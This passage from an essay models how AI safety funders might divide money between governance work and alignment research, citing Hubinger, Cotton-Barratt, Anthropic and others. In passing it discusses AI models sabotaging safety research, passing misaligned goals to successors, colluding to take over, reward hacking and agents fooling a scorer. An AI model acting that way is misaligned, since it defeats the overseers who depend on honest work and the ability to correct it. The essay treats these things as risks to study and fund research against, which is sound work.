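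If benefits grow with the square root of spending, returns diminish more slowly, and quadrupling spending doubles the benefit. The ratio of management to solution spending becomes the square of q/((1 − q)W). With q = 0.7 and W = 1, that ratio is about 5.4 to 1, so management work gets 84% of the budget.

Both versions treat the two efforts as independent. But a training method that no company adopts protects nobody, and an official with the power to stop a release can't do much without a way to tell which releases are dangerous. If safety is the product of the two efforts, m(1 − m), it is highest when m is one half. The value of q makes no difference, because safety is the same product in both cases. A 70/30 split would produce 16% less safety than an even one.

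| q | W | Share for management, logarithmic returns | Share for management, square-root returns | Share for management, product of efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 19% | 5% | 50% |

Small errors in the split cost little. With logarithmic returns and W = 1, splitting the money evenly is as bad as cutting the budget by 8% if q = 0.7, but by 31% if q = 0.9. Board members who agree on W but disagree about q can average their estimates of q, because the expected benefit is linear in q.

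W is harder to set. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who looks after everyone's welfare and expects advanced AI to raise economic growth to 30% a year. The planner would develop the AI only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%, which implies that extinction is about 350 times as bad as the extra growth is good. With W = 350 and q = 0.9, management work would get 2.5% of the budget.

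W shouldn't be based only on how bad a failure is, because it should also reflect how much the money can do. If an irrecoverable failure is 100 times as bad as a recoverable one, but a dollar of solution work is only a tenth as effective against it as a dollar of management work is against the recoverable one, W is 10. Even a good programme may have a small effect, as Paul Christiano's modest estimate for ARC suggests.

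### Counting what others already fund

The formula describes how the whole field should divide its money, so a funder has to account for what others spend. Suppose the field already spends 100 units, 60 of them on management, which is roughly consistent with the earlier estimate of technical staff. A funder with 20 new units and a target of 70% wants management to get 84 of the new total of 120. That requires 24 more units, so the funder gives all 20 to management, which raises its share to 67%.

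A funder with q = 0.9 and W = 10 would want about 57 of the 120 units to go to management. The field already has 60 there, so the funder would put all 20 of its units into solution work. A funder would split its money only if its target share for management were between 50% and 67%.

Cotton-Barratt counts all the resources a problem will receive before people need the solution, including future ones. Counting future resources can reverse the answer. If companies will add 60 units of management work anyway, the field will have 120 units on management and 40 on solution work. The funder with a 70% target for management should then put only 6 of the 20 units into management and 14 into solution work.

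Other funders may also react. If a second funder has 20 units and wants the field's money split evenly between management and solution work, it will respond to 20 new units of management work by putting all its money into solution work. The field ends up with 80 units on management and 60 on solution work, the same as if both funders had split their money evenly. Funders who know each other's targets could at least let whichever of them is better at judging a grant handle it.

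### Where the model goes wrong

Informed people disagree about q. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's essay argued that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", as engineers do with bridges. New models are expensive and improve gradually during training, so the commenter doesn't expect a single release to gain a decisive advantage. Hubinger agreed that this was unlikely, but worries that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research. If it helped design its successor, it could give the successor its own goals and leave any takeover to that model. There might then be no small failures to learn from, even if progress were smooth.

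They also disagreed about whether the gap between one model and the next is growing, which affects how well lessons from older models apply to newer ones. Hubinger thinks it is, because the length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. Another commenter replied that indices based on benchmark scores rise in a straight line, so the answer depends on the unit of measurement. Neither could name a unit that everyone accepts.

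Hubinger's estimates give a starting range for q. In early 2024, he put the chance of catastrophe from training that brings out a misaligned character in a model at 10–15%, and from training on long tasks in the real world at 20–25%. He now adds 1–5% for misalignment from the initial training on text. The total is between 20% and 45%, depending on how much these risks overlap. If all these catastrophes would be irrecoverable and no others would, q is between 0.55 and 0.8.

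Each kind of work also helps the other, since incident records are useful to theorists and interpretability tools are useful to investigators. If each dollar spent on one kind also does a fifth of a dollar's worth of the other's job, then with logarithmic returns the 70% target rises to 80%, because the smaller side already benefits from spending on the larger one. A wrong split also does less harm, because each side gets some benefit from the other's funding.

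Logarithmic returns are a better assumption for a problem of unknown difficulty than for a reporting office, whose costs people can estimate fairly well. An office with three staff may achieve almost nothing and one with thirty may do the whole job, so a small funder might do better to fully fund one project than to divide the money in the recommended proportions. Cotton-Barratt warns that his models' results depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption.

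The model's most questionable assumption is that solution work always helps in the irrecoverable case. If alignment is impossible for very capable systems, the only protection is not to build them, and funding theory helps mainly by producing evidence that alignment is impossible. People can also change q. Spreading power among many systems, or stopping agents from coordinating, would make more failures recoverable, and that takes both technical research and regulation.

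### Portfolios built on scenarios

A funder can avoid choosing a single value of q by planning for several levels of difficulty. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company described three kinds of scenario and what it would do in each:

- **Optimistic:** Existing methods are already largely enough. Safety research mostly speeds up beneficial uses, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with misuse and shifts in power.
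- **Intermediate:** Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems.
- **Pessimistic:** Safety is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous systems.

Anthropic concentrated on the intermediate scenarios, where it thought research could make the most difference. Unlike the formula, this rule directs money to the cases where it would matter, rather than to the most likely or worst cases. Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone built a very powerful system.

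Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as it stood in May 2026, is a later form of the plan, organised by type of protection instead. One of its seven dated goals comes under alignment. The others include automated investigations of attacks, better security and detailed monitoring of the company's own AI development. Anthropic also postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements. The roadmap doesn't cover all of Anthropic's research, so it isn't evidence that the company cut its solution work. But dated goals favour work that a manager can schedule over research that nobody can promise to finish by a set date, such as a theory of generalisation.

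Others have tried to work out which scenario is real. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of alignment difficulty that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem (a famously hard question in computer science), to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands the scale and treats research as a way to handle progressively harder cases.

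*How hard a problem is alignment?*, a 2026 post, estimates how much work alignment will take. Making steam engines safe took about 15,000–30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Alignment has received between 3,600 and 27,000 so far, and the post guesses that the work is 10–20% done. At the post's middle figure of 10,000, the whole job would take 50,000–100,000 person-years, and a field of 5,000 people would need another eight to 18 years to finish it. These numbers are very rough. AI models made many of the estimates, and two of them differed severalfold on how much work people had already done.

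The difficulty of alignment affects more than how to divide the budget. If alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, the post argues for far more money. If it is closer to solving P versus NP, or to impossible, the post argues for an enforced pause.

Cook and Corlouer's fuller model, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), divides spending between research and influence over AI development, which only roughly match solution and management work. It includes several levels of difficulty, competition that makes influence more expensive, and an S-shaped curve on which early spending achieves little. The best split was roughly half and half in every scenario they tabulated. When they treated the two as perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, because it was cheaper under their assumptions. The even split is therefore only as reliable as their guess about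 how well research and influence can substitute for each other. The model also assumes that one funder controls all the money.

Timing also affects how to divide the budget. Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at later arrival. He multiplied three median estimates, mostly from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, work aimed at it was 1.5 times as well targeted, and the later case would receive ten times as much total effort. Extra work on the early case therefore came out about three times as valuable. Individual guesses about total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much for the later case. With the other two medians unchanged, extra early work could be worth between about half and ten times as much as later work.

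In a second version, where today's work attracts more work later, preparing for later arrival came out about 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for early arrival. These estimates date from 2015, when few people expected human-level AI soon. Anthropic now considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which makes early arrival much more likely. A funder should be wary of theory programmes that produce results only after a decade, unless rules are likely to slow development.

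### What each view finds missing in the other

| Portfolio that tends to omit it | Neglected area | What to pay for first |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | Institutions that AI use overwhelms | Exercises in which a public body and AI developers respond together to a flood of automated filings |
| Solution | Harm across borders, from a system legal in one country and illegal in another | Agreements on who investigates and who pays |
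| Solution | Adoption of new methods | A trial at a company, with the cost and delay published |
| Management | Oversight of systems whose work people can't check | Tests in which weaker reviewers supervise stronger models |
| Management | Models that sabotage safety research | Planted sabotage in real research code, with a count of what reviewers catch |
| Management | Training on long tasks that reward gaining resources | Small models deliberately trained this way, for study |
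| Management | The decision not to build | A written procedure saying who decides and on what evidence |
| Both | Coordination among AI agents | Experiments on when agents collude, and on rules that detect and repair it |

Research on coordination among agents is the best choice for a funder who can't settle on q, since both sides have reasons to want it. Großmann, who is concerned about harm to society, cites proposals to test whether rules, sanctions and repair mechanisms stop agents from exhausting shared computing power. Carlsmith calls AI coordination a neglected research area and worries that a coordinated group might be able to take over. The same experiments could inform work on both problems.

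### Evidence that should move q

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends putting serious resources into finding out how hard alignment is. Trouble fixing deception, reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the intended task) or jailbreaks would suggest it is hard. Methods that keep reducing these problems as models grow would suggest it is easier, and would also show that lessons from small failures carry over, which is the main thing q measures.

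Several other observations should change the estimate:

- **Raise q:** Older models reliably catch sabotage planted by newer ones. Companies stop repeating each other's incidents. Forecasts of a new model's behaviour, based on its predecessors, stay accurate.
- **Lower q:** Agents hide from people as carefully as OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer. A fix works on one generation and fails on the next. Someone discovers a model's sabotage only after its successor is in use.
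- **Barely move q:** Current models behave well in tests and ordinary use.

Good behaviour by current models is weak evidence that failures are recoverable, because it is likely whether or not they are. Suppose a funder starts with a 70% probability that failures are recoverable (q = 0.7), and thinks current models would behave well with 90% probability if failures are recoverable and 85% if they aren't. Seeing good behaviour raises q only to 0.71.

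A harder test is more informative. If a fix has a 90% chance of surviving the next generation in the recoverable case and a 60% chance in the other, success raises q to 0.78 and failure lowers it to 0.37. With W = 1 and logarithmic returns, the management share would become 78% after a success or 37% after a failure.

Funders should write down these probabilities before they see the result, when they have less reason to explain away bad news. They also need uncommitted money to act on the result. Suppose a funder starts with a 70% management share, commits 80% of the year's budget at that split, and holds back the rest. If the fix fails, putting the whole reserve into solution work lowers the management share only to 56%. Getting to 37% would require changing the next year's budget, or making grants whose terms let the funder end them early.
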